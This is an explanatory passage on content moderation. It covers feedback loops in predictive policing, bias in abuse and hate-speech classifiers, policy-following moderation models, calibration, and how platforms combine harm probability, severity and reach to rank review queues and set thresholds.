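Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor, on Oakland's drug crime records to make a forecast for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. In a further simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those extra crimes to the data. The forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the places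 the algorithm was already targeting.

The study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions, as The Markup (2021) pointed out, and PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison, and that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from the same records. PredPol's founders later did their own research in Los Angeles and said that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This may well be true, but analysts who work from the same records as the software can make the same mistake.

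*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day the system draws a ball, sends its one officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the system adds another ball of that colour.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the proportion of red balls settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, rather than reliably settling at one half. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the system eventually sends the officer to B every time.

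The shift towards B can be very slow. In this model, B's count grows roughly as A's count to the power of 1.1. If they start equal, A's count has to grow more than a billionfold before B gets 90% of the patrols. The shift can be much faster when the rates are further apart and the system forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. To represent forgetting, they removed each ball from the urn with a 1% chance per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the busier area's share of patrols moved towards 100%, when it should have been 56.7%.

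Crimes that residents report reduce the error, because they are recorded whether or not an officer is there. If the system gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries, the formula in the paper puts the busier Oakland area's share at about 60%, close to the true figure. But the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, and users in the example with the two kinds of threat do not report threats that way.

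Ensign and colleagues propose correcting this by discarding some of the records. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system should discard 90% of the crimes that officers find there and only 10% of those they find in the other area. In their simulations, this brought the urn back to the true ratio. Weighting each record by one divided by its chance of discovery has much the same effect. For the platform's first month, this would count the 800 blunt threats as 800 / 0.8 = 1,000 and the 300 veiled ones as 300 / 0.3 = 1,000.

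The 0.3 is hard to estimate because someone has to look at posts that nobody reported, for instance by drawing a random sample. If nobody ever reviews a certain kind of threat, there is no record to weight.

### A classifier for child abuse images

Outsiders usually cannot tell which cases a company's classifier misses. On 16 November 2026, however, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. A model card describes how developers built and tested a model. Unlike hash matching, the classifier can flag new images. The card was the first for a classifier of this kind, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes free safety software and connected it to the classifier for the launch.

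OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that runs the US hotline for such reports. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement and the card's main figures.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9), and reviewers would have far fewer images to look at. The comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss.

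The card also gives recall by group. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups it reports. Readers could easily miss this gap if they saw only overall recall. If images tagged as Black made up a tenth of the test set and recall on the rest were 87%, overall recall would still be about 84%.

Nobody has established the cause of the gap. The training data may contain too few images of Black children. The images in that group may also differ in other ways, such as the children's ages or image quality. ROOST notes that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children, so a group with more of them would have lower recall for that reason alone. The tags record estimated race, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. They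 say OpenAI should investigate the causes and show improvement.

Selective labels could matter here too, because an archive of past cases holds only abuse that somebody detected and reported. A few companies make the overwhelming majority of hotline reports, and ROOST cautions that hotline figures reflect detection and reporting, not the true volume of abuse. Abuse on services that seldom report may therefore be rare in both the training and test data, so measured recall would not reveal the omission.

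Three companies that tried the classifier early also supplied figures, which Newsroom America reported together.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images | Precision, but only among the highest scores |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company punished a user after a flag |
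| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall, for one type of material |

The 72%, 25% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the classifier works best for SafetyKit. A company can confirm that an image is abusive without banning anyone, or ban a user for something else it finds while investigating. None of the three figures measures the gap between racial groups.

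### Dialect and hate-speech labels

In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity, and that models trained on the data reproduced the link. The models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect "offensive" as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Some of the bias therefore came from the labelling instructions, which developers can easily change. Some of the tweets that escaped the label may still have been abusive, because an annotator who is trying to be fair might also excuse real abuse.

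In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same kind of bias in all five. They warned that such systems would harm the groups that online abuse most often targets.

The bias has persisted beyond those datasets. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity model, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for Standard American English. For "identity hate", the ratio was 8.8. These ratios compare average scores, so the number of harmless posts a platform wrongly flags also depends on its threshold.

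Similar errors occur in the reward models used to train chatbots. These models learn from people's preferences how to score a language model's answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences less accurately on African American Language, by about 4% on average, and frequently preferred the mainstream version of a text. Unrepresentative preference data is one possible source of such biases, according to the paper.

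A model can mistake a friendly use of a slur for hate speech. HateCheck, a set of test posts from 2021, includes slurs that members of a group use among themselves with affection or pride. The four models in the original test classified only about 18% to 40% of these posts correctly, but they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. If so, adding more examples of group members using slurs this way would help.

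Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current language models built to screen for unsafe content. The researchers checked how well each system separated harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording, using native speakers as the standard. The systems fell short of that standard in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

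A low false-alarm rate can hide a system's failure to detect threats. Suppose a system can barely process a language and flags 1% of messages in it almost at random. Its false-alarm rate will be about 1%, which looks favorable to the language's speakers, but it will miss about 99% of the threats against them. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated on this measure. They therefore want developers to test how a remedy for either false alarms or missed threats affects both. Raising the threshold for flagging messages in a dialect spares its speakers some false alarms but also gives them less protection.

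### Labelling from a written policy

Some newer systems can start without a platform's own labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a platform supplies a written policy along with each post, and the model reasons about whether the post breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts this with the traditional method, in which a classifier infers what breaks the policy from many labelled examples.

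This is an advantage for rare harms. If a platform learns that men are sending former partners photographs of their own front doors, it can add a sentence to the policy the same afternoon, without first collecting a thousand examples. It also weakens the feedback loop, because if nobody retrains the model on posts it flagged earlier, its scores can't drift the way the scores for veiled threats did.

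Someone still has to write the policy, though, and one that defines a threat as a statement of intent to cause physical injury excludes the remark about the curtains just as effectively as a majority vote does. The procedure for applying the policy also matters. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested several models on posts from Bluesky, a social network. It asked one of them, Shieldstral, ten questions about each post, one for each type of harm, and assigned the type with the highest score if that score reached 0.5. Under this rule, a post that scores 0.7 for a mild harm and 0.6 for a threat gets the milder label.

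The model's reading of the policy depends on its earlier training. It has to recognise threats in different dialects and languages, and the two screening models that Sabadin and colleagues tested had trouble with this. A model may also need special training to follow a policy. *CoPE* (2025) describes a fairly small model fine-tuned on contradictory policy examples. The model matched or beat the accuracy of much larger models for several kinds of harm, and a platform can change its policy without retraining it, but people or other models had to produce the training examples.

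OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents a model that, unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, receives no policy when it classifies a conversation, so its 14 categories have to come from training.

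The OpenAI report adds that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and take a lot of computing power. A platform with millions of posts a day might therefore use a model like this to label a sample, then train a faster classifier on those labels. The classifier would again depend on a labelled set, but a single model would replace the five labellers, so there would be no disagreement between them to record.

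A language model's labels can differ widely from people's. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared the two on Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news articles. One model, Haiku, labelled about 1.25 million comments and called 22.3% of them toxic, roughly three times the share in the human labels. It flagged 65% of the comments that people had called toxic and 19% of the others. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. Human labels can also be wrong, but a classifier trained on Haiku's labels would send reviewers a very different set of comments from one trained on human labels.

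To find out which queue is better, the platform needs test posts with reliable answers. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image models that must adapt to changing policies, bases its answers on explicit rules and on image attributes decided by vote. Outsiders can audit such answers, but a vote can still be wrong. If a platform draws its test posts from last year's user reports and settles the answers by majority vote, the test will contain few veiled threats and label most of them harmless, so a model that correctly identifies "Love the new curtains" as a threat will lose a mark.

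## How likelihood, severity and reach are combined into an order

Even a classifier with good labels gives a platform only a probability for each post. To put posts in order, the platform also has to decide how bad each kind of harm is and estimate how many people each post will reach. The basic rule multiplies the three:

priority = probability of harm × severity weight × expected exposure

The classifier supplies the probability, though in practice it predicts whether a post breaks a rule. The severity weight is a number that sets how much worse the system counts one kind of harm than another. A classifier can't learn this weight from yes-or-no labels, so someone has to choose it. The company's policy staff might do this, perhaps drawing on surveys, experts or the law. Expected exposure is a forecast of views, usually made by another model based on how the post has spread so far.

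If the estimates of likelihood, severity and reach are all correct and every view does the same harm, their product is the expected harm from the post if nobody stops it.

### Versions of the formula

Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) already listed the three factors that Meta names today, but gave no formula. Facebook researchers gave more detail in *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes a simulator the company used to test changes to its review queues before making them. The paper defines a post's "review value" as roughly the bad experiences that a review prevents, relative to the effort it takes. This value depends on views, review time and severity, which the system has to predict before the review.

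One of their formulas monitors fast-spreading posts on three topics:

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that a post is about civic matters, health or COVID-19, and each w is the weight for that topic. In the simulations, raising the weights led reviewers to cover more of these posts and fewer widely seen posts overall. A weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain with a modest overall loss. Because of the "max", a post gets a boost at that weight only if the classifier gives it more than a 25% chance of being about one of the topics.

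Other versions drop or add a term. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) uses predicted violating views, the probability of a violation times the number of views. That measure has no severity weight, so a view of an insult counts as much as a view of a death threat. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a measure called integrity value:

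integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant looks like a technical detail, but it can decide whether anyone reads a threat that only its target will see.

### Ten thousand insults and fifty threats

Suppose a platform has 10,000 suspected insults, each scored 0.95, and 50 suspected threats, each scored 0.40. Reviewers have time for 500 posts. For now, assume that every post will get the same number of views and that the scores are accurate. An insult has a severity weight of 1.

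| Weight of a threat | Priority of an insult | Priority of a threat | Insults reviewed | Threats reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 500 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 450 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 4.00 | 450 | 50 |

With equal weights, nobody reads any of the threats, and doubling the weight on threats doesn't change that. The order flips at a weight of 0.95 / 0.40 = 2.375. Above that, all 50 threats come first, and raising the weight further has no effect. On a real platform, scores would vary within each category, so threats would move up gradually as the weight increased, but changing the weight would still affect the order only within a certain range.

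Choosing a weight above 2.375 means that reviewers use the 50 places to find about 20 real threats instead of about 47 real insults.

Reach can easily affect the order more than the weight does. If each insult will get 1,000 views and each threat only 10, a threat has to count 237.5 times as much as an insult to come first. Adding a constant of 1,000 to everyone's views, as in the integrity value formula, reduces that ratio to about 4.7. An engineer who picks the constant therefore decides how much private threats count, perhaps without realising it.

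Review time also affects the order. Suppose views are equal again, but a threat takes five minutes to judge and an insult takes 30 seconds. If the platform ranks posts by the harm that reviewers can prevent per minute, the flipping point rises tenfold, to 23.75. This is a sensible way to use scarce time, but it lowers the rank of posts that need more thought.

### When the scores are badly calibrated

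Multiplying a score by a weight makes sense only if the score is an accurate probability. Suppose the platform counts a threat as twice as bad as an insult, but its threat classifier was trained on few threats and scores them too low, so that 80% of the 50 posts it scores 0.40 are real threats. The formula gives each of these posts 0.80, which ranks them below the insults, and they all go unread. With the correct probability, each would get 1.60 and they would rank first. The platform therefore misses 40 real threats because of the inaccurate scores, even though its weight is adequate.

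The error can also be in the opposite direction. If only 10% of those posts are real threats and the platform uses a weight of 5, it reads all 50 and finds five threats. At that weight, five threats count as much as 25 insults, but the platform passed over about 47 insults to find them.

Current language models often have this problem. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose open models on 1,398 items, about half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. Among the five that Hu ranked, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.127 to 0.368. Hu then corrected each model by dividing the logarithm of the odds by a single number, called a temperature. This shrank the gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any model's verdicts or the order of its confidence scores.

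Calibration can change the ranking unless all posts have the same weight, because with different weights the order depends on the ratio between two scores as well as which is higher. A temperature of 2, for example, takes the square root of the odds, which lowers the insults' score from 0.95 to 0.81 and raises the threats' score from 0.40 to 0.45. The insults still score higher, but the weight above which threats rank first falls from about 2.4 to 1.8, so a platform that gives threats a weight of 2 now reads them first.

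### Facebook's "worst of the worst" project

In 2019, Facebook's rules treated attacks on White people the same as attacks on Black people. In terms of the formula, every kind of hate speech had the same severity weight. Facebook researchers had been studying the consequences in a two-year project called "worst of the worst", or WoW. Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg reconstructed the project in The Washington Post in November 2021 from internal documents and anonymous sources.

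The researchers showed 75 real examples of hate speech to more than 10,000 Facebook users in an online survey and asked how harmful each one was. Of the ten posts that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and White people. The team expected objections from the company's leaders, who had a reputation for appeasing the right, so it also travelled to Southern states to ask White conservatives. These conservatives largely agreed about which posts were worst.

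Facebook's software was finding a different kind of hate speech. An internal document from April 2020 said that roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to takedown was contempt, inferiority and disgust directed at White people and men. Yet in 2019, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful was aimed at four groups: Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people and Jews. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is based on takedowns and the other on user reports, but the survey results are consistent with the reports. Meanwhile, Facebook was telling the public that its software proactively caught more than 80% of hate speech.

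The researchers found several reasons for the mismatch, and each needs a different remedy.

The rules did not distinguish between targets, so "White people are stupid" counted the same as an antisemitic slur. Even a perfect classifier following these rules would not have prioritized the slur. Severity weights can correct this.

Facebook had also barred its software from automatically deleting many slurs, because the software couldn't reliably tell an attack from a friendly or colloquial use within a community. This was a reasonable precaution, but it exempted some of the worst language from automatic removal. While the bar is in place, giving these slurs more weight can't get them deleted automatically, so the platform needs reviewers to read the posts or a classifier that can use context to identify attacks.

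Finally, the algorithms concentrated on milder, more frequent content, such as "men are pigs", rather than on rarer, more harmful posts. A higher weight can move a rare attack that scores 0.40 up the order, as in the threats example. But it does very little for an attack that scores 0.01 because the classifier was trained on hardly any similar posts.

In December 2019 the team was ready to present a proposal to senior executives, including Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy. The software would automatically remove hate speech only if it attacked one of five groups: Black people, Jews, LGBTQ people, Muslims and people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats of violence against anyone. Moderators would review other attacks that users reported. The researchers hoped to add more groups after retraining the software.

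Kaplan and other leaders rejected the most substantive changes in February 2020. Three people familiar with the decision said the leaders thought the plan protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism. For example, it would have ended automatic deletion of attacks on women and Mexicans. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might resist because they regarded hatred of trans people as an expression of opinion.

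Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told The Washington Post that Kaplan objected because the software would no longer delete some hate speech. Stone's examples were statements that women are inferior and expressions of contempt for multiracial people. The second example is puzzling, since multiracial people were among the five protected groups.

The executives did approve one part, which was to stop automatically deleting contemptuous comments about White people, men and Americans. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) had reported this change as Facebook was introducing it. Such comments still broke the rules and users could still report them, but the software now classed them as "low-sensitivity". Facebook also scored types of attack by their perceived harm, so that removing "Gay people are disgusting"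 took priority over removing "Men are pigs".

The change meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. Makhijani and colleagues report that Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020, or about 240,000 a day, so the change affected around 4% of them. This is hard to reconcile with the 90% figure if both refer to all of Facebook. The 90% probably describes a narrower set of takedowns, such as those in one country.

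Automatic deletion doesn't use reviewers' time, so deleting fewer insults about men doesn't by itself remove any more slurs. The change did address a different complaint, that the software was deleting Black users' posts about discrimination because they criticised White people. The executives' objection about the groups left out was fair, but it applied to deletion. Leaving women off the list gave attacks on them zero weight in automatic deletion. In a ranked queue, Facebook could have given attacks on women a lower weight than the worst attacks and still kept them in line for review.

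### Where severity weights come from

Facebook asked its users, but a platform can also ask experts, have people compare posts in pairs, or follow the law. These methods produce different kinds of numbers.

Experts usually sort harms into levels. *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), on how fact-checkers can choose what to check first, mentions a severity framework that draws on legal, law-enforcement and medical perspectives. These won't always lead to the same ranking, since a post can be a serious crime without injuring anybody. *DISARM* (2022) cites work by Scheuerman and colleagues with 52 participants that divides online harm into physical, emotional, relational and financial harm. These four types have no common unit, so to put them in one queue, someone has to decide, for example, how much stolen money is as bad as a month of fear.

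Severity levels are not weights, either. Experts who put insults at level 2 and threats at level 4 on a five-point scale may mean only that threats are worse. If a developer uses those numbers as weights, a threat counts twice as much as an insult, which in the earlier example is too little to get any threat reviewed.

Some evidence on how to convert levels into weights comes from *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021). The study surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries and found that perceived severity rose exponentially as content got worse. If each level is twice as bad as the one below, a threat at level 4 counts four times as much as an insult at level 2, and all 50 threats come first. The exponential pattern was similar across countries, but people differed considerably in how they ranked particular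 kinds of content. A platform that uses one set of weights worldwide will therefore apply some countries' priorities to others.

Like majority votes among labellers, survey averages can also miss harms that few respondents recognise.

With pairwise comparison, people only have to say which of two posts is worse. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method from 1952, turns many such answers into a strength s for each post:

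chance that people judge A worse than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If 80% of people judge a threat worse than an insult, the threat's strength is four times the insult's. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Carlson and Montgomery, in which scores from comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings.

These strengths measure how consistently people agree, not how much worse one thing is than another, so using them as severity weights without further evidence would be a mistake. If 99% of people said that losing £11 is worse than losing £10, the model would give the larger loss 99 times the strength of the smaller one, although it is only 10% bigger.

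A language model can make the comparisons too. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025), a model picks the more harmful post from every pair in a feed. Each pick raises that post's score, and the system moves posts with higher scores further down the feed. If the model classifies neither post as harmful, neither score goes up. The platform doesn't have to choose weights, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of posts. A feed of 30 posts has 435 pairs, while the queue of 10,050 insults and threats has about 50 million.

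The law lists certain offences as priority offences. An offence is either on the list or not, and Ofcom's *draft consolidated version of u2u code* doesn't specify how many times worse a listed offence is than an unlisted one. A provider can use the list as a reason to raise a weight, but it still has to choose the number.

Some harm builds up over many posts. When self-harm content became a priority offence in Britain, Ofcom warned that repeated exposure "contributes to the normalisation of self-harm" (Computer Weekly, 2026). A teenager who sees 200 such posts in a month may be in more danger than 200 people who see one each, but the formula gives both cases the same total. To tell them apart, a platform would have to count exposure per person.

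Disagreement about weights matters only where it changes the order. In the queue of insults and threats, people who think a threat is three times as bad as an insult want the same 500 posts reviewed as people who think it is fifty times as bad. A platform can find out where such disagreement matters by running its queue with different weights, as Facebook did with its topic weights in the simulator.

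### Forecasting how far a post will spread

The reach that matters is the number of views still to come, which a platform has to predict. Reach looks like the most objective of the three factors because a platform can count the views that have already happened.

*Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (Gupta, Gorle and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can predict the growth of a chain of tweets and retweets from its first 30 minutes. The researchers used 1,774 chains about 295 claims, training a model on four-fifths of the claims and testing it on the rest. A model given only the number of retweets in the first half hour explained about 31% of the variation in later growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Adding measures of how evenly the retweets were spread across generations of sharing and over time raised this only to 32%.

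The measures seemed to help more with the 97 test chains that already had at least 15 posts after half an hour, where the figure rose from 25% to 40%. This gain is uncertain because there are so few chains, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Across all the test chains, the better model's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about three. When the scores are multiplied, a threefold error in reach changes the result as much as a threefold error in the severity weight. The order of insults and threats flipped at 2.4, so an ordinary forecasting error is large enough to cancel the effect of a carefully chosen weight. A platform with full data on views might do better. Gupta and colleagues had only retweet data, and they note that growth in retweets doesn't measure how many people saw a claim.

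Removing a post stops its views, so the platform can't observe how far it would have spread. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* notes that reliable estimates need complete view histories of violating posts. Only the posts that the platform missed or left up have complete histories, and they may have spread differently from the ones it caught.

### One score or several

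A single score also hides why a post ranks where it does. In *Beyond Truth Discovery*, Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rated 600 false claims about hurricanes and wildfires separately for how believable they were and how harmful they would be if believed. A claim that Hurricane Milton had flooded Disney World was believable but fairly harmless. A claim that the hurricane had exposed trafficking tunnels under the park could be harmful, but few people would believe it. The most severe claims were both believable and harmful, such as one that disaster survivors would have to repay $750 in government aid, which could stop people from applying for it.

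Suppose the flood claim has a 90% chance of being believed and a harm of 1, while the tunnel claim has a 9% chance and a harm of 10. Multiplying chance by harm gives 0.9 for both, but they need different responses. A short correction would deal with the flood claim. The tunnel claim needs monitoring, because if a well-known account vouches for it, its chance of being believed could rise several times over while its harm stays at 10.

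The two judgments may also not be equally reliable. Given human-rated examples as a guide, GPT-5.1 agreed with the annotators' majority on believability for 91% of claims but on harmfulness for only 72%. It matched the majority on both for 67%. Most of its errors were on harmfulness, which a combined score would not show. The weaker judgment varies by model. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, did slightly better on harmfulness than on believability.

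Gupta and colleagues make a similar case for misinformation queues. They propose showing reviewers the growth forecast alongside a separate score, based on the first 15 replies, for whether a claim resembles earlier true or false ones. They would keep the two scores separate "rather than collapsing them prematurely", so that a fast-growing claim still gets attention when the replies are ambiguous. They add that a low growth forecast can justify moving a claim down the queue, but not certifying it as safe.

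A stronger reason is that, in their own results, the best reply-based score without direct judgments of accuracy would rank a true claim and a false one correctly about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Multiplying a moderately useful forecast by such a score would mostly add noise.

Still, a reviewer can open only one post at a time, so the posts need a single order. If reviewers see two separate scores and choose for themselves, each will combine the scores differently, and nobody will be able to check the rule. Keeping the factors separate is most useful before they are combined, when a platform is testing the inputs, and afterwards, when it wants to know why a post waited.

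A platform can also avoid putting everything into one product. For reports that needed quick attention, Facebook's researchers considered a formula that adds a term for waiting time:

priority = probability of escalation + α × (a function that rises with waiting time)

With a higher α, fewer reports missed their deadline, but the urgent ones waited longer.

They also simulated two ways of dividing reviewers among three groups of queues, A, B and C, where most of the valuable work was in A and C. Under a strict order, reviewers finished A before starting B, and B before C. In the alternative, 40% of reviewers' requests for work went to B and 60% to A and C together. The strict order prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, because they spent nearly all their time on A. With more reviewers, the 40/60 split prevented more, because valuable posts in C no longer had to wait for B to empty.

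Reserved shares avoid the need to compare unlike harms. If the platform in the example sets aside 50 of its 500 places for suspected threats, reviewers read 50 suspected threats regardless of the weight or how badly the scores are calibrated. But if a riot brings 500 suspected threats in one morning, the reserved places cover only a tenth of them, while reviewers spend the other 450 places on insults.

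## Where the threshold is set and what each error costs

The threshold determines which posts get any attention, and ranking determines which of those a reviewer opens first. A lower threshold catches more threats but produces more false alarms, so a platform needs a rule for weighing missed threats against false alarms.

### The cost rule

Take the threat under the photograph, which scored 0.62, and assume that the score is accurate, so that 62 of every 100 posts like it are real threats. If the platform acts on such a post, it makes a mistake only when the post is harmless. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake only when the post is harmful. Write P for the probability of harm, C_FA for the cost of a false alarm and C_M for the cost of a miss:

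expected cost of acting = (1 − P) × C_FA

expected cost of doing nothing = P × C_M

Acting is the better choice, or at least no worse, when the first cost is no higher than the second. Rearranged, that gives:

act when P ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the platform should act once the probability of harm reaches 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, whereas if a false alarm is nine times as bad, it should wait until 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to price either mistake in pounds. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that errors can also be measured in wasted time or the severity of an illness. Under this rule it can be right to act on something that is probably harmless, as when a bank in Elkan's example refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

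The rule also lets us infer from a platform's threshold how it weighs the two errors. A platform that automatically removes posts when the estimated probability of a violation reaches 0.95 is behaving as if a wrongful removal were 19 times as bad as leaving a violating post up (0.95 / 0.05). That may be reasonable for insults, but it is hard to defend for threats to life if the platform takes no other action on posts below the threshold.

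How much harm a false alarm does also depends on the action. If the platform deletes a harmless post, the author loses the post and perhaps the account, whereas sending it to a reviewer takes a minute or so of that person's time. The threat at 0.62 is well below a deletion threshold of 0.95 but far above any sensible threshold for human review.

People sometimes disagree widely about the ratio between the costs of the two errors. In criminal justice, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to identify a future offender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly rating someone high-risk. Those ratios put the threshold between 0.28 and 0.06.

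A platform can also easily count a cost twice. Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. If a platform assigns a cost of 9 to each threat it misses and a benefit of 9 to each threat it catches, it counts the same harm twice, and its threshold drops from 0.10 to 1/19, or about 0.05.

### When a person can check first

With human review, a platform has three options for each post: leave it up, send it to a reviewer, or remove it automatically. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out the best choice on the assumption that the reviewer is always right. If a review costs C_R, it is better than leaving the post alone when P × C_M is more than C_R, and better than automatic removal when (1 − P) × C_FA is more than C_R. That gives two thresholds:

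review from P = C_R / C_M

remove automatically from P = 1 − C_R / C_FA

In the paper's heart failure example, the system clears patients below 0.05, refers those from 0.05 to 0.8 for manual review, and decides automatically above 0.8. Costs of 1 for a review, 5 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss would produce these thresholds. If the review cost were high enough, the middle band would disappear and leave only the cost rule's single threshold.

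Real reviewers miss some threats. If only one in five would recognise "Love the new curtains" as a threat, reviewing such a message prevents only a fifth of the expected harm. With the same costs, the threshold for review then rises from 0.05 to 0.25. Ordinary review is therefore hardest to justify for the messages that reviewers understand least, and the better remedy is probably a reviewer who does understand them.

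### When the reviewers run out

These formulas assume that the platform can buy as many reviews as it wants at the same price. Usually it has a fixed number of reviewers, and their capacity limits how low the threshold can be. In the following example, reviewers can read 3,000 posts a day and the scores are accurate.

| Score | Posts a day | Real threats | Running total of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
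| 0.80 | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| 0.40 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,500 |
| 0.20 | 1,500 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.10 | 4,000 | 400 | 7,000 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 500 | 17,000 |

If missing a threat is 20 times as bad as reviewing a post, the platform should review every post that scores 0.05 or higher, which is 17,000 posts. Its reviewers can only get through those that score 0.20 or higher, so they find 1,100 of the 2,000 threats, or 55%. If a riot doubles the number of posts at every score, they get only as far as 0.40 and find 40% of the threats. The threshold has then risen in practice without anyone deciding to raise it, and the policy document still gives the old figure.

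The gap between the two thresholds is a reason to hire more reviewers, because each extra review at 0.10 prevents 0.10 × 20 = 2 units of harm on average and costs 1.

When several kinds of harm share a queue and there are too few reviewers to read every post, each kind has a different probability threshold. Suppose that reach is equal and that the last post anyone reads has a priority of 0.5. An insult with a severity weight of 1 then needs a probability of at least 0.5 to be read, while a threat with a weight of 10 needs only 0.05. Raising the weight on threats lowers their threshold and tends to raise the threshold for insults, because reviewers then read more threats and have less time for insults.

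A platform can also save reviewers time by automatically clearing posts that score below the lower of the two thresholds. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes using large language models to take posts out of review queues in certain circumstances, when the company is "highly confident" that they break no rule. But if the model mistakes the remark about the curtains for a compliment, no reviewer will read it.

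### Why the scores have to be calibrated

Like the priority formula, the cost rule works only if the score is an accurate probability. Calibration is the name for this property. Among all the posts with a score of 0.8, 80% should turn out to be harmful, and likewise for every other score:

P(harmful | score = s) = s

A platform never knows the true probability for a particular post, only the score. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if the scores are calibrated and the platform has no other information, it can do no better than to apply the rule as if the scores were the true probabilities.

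The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecast chance of rain was between 40% and 49%. That is 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low, an error that could not have been detected from any single forecast.

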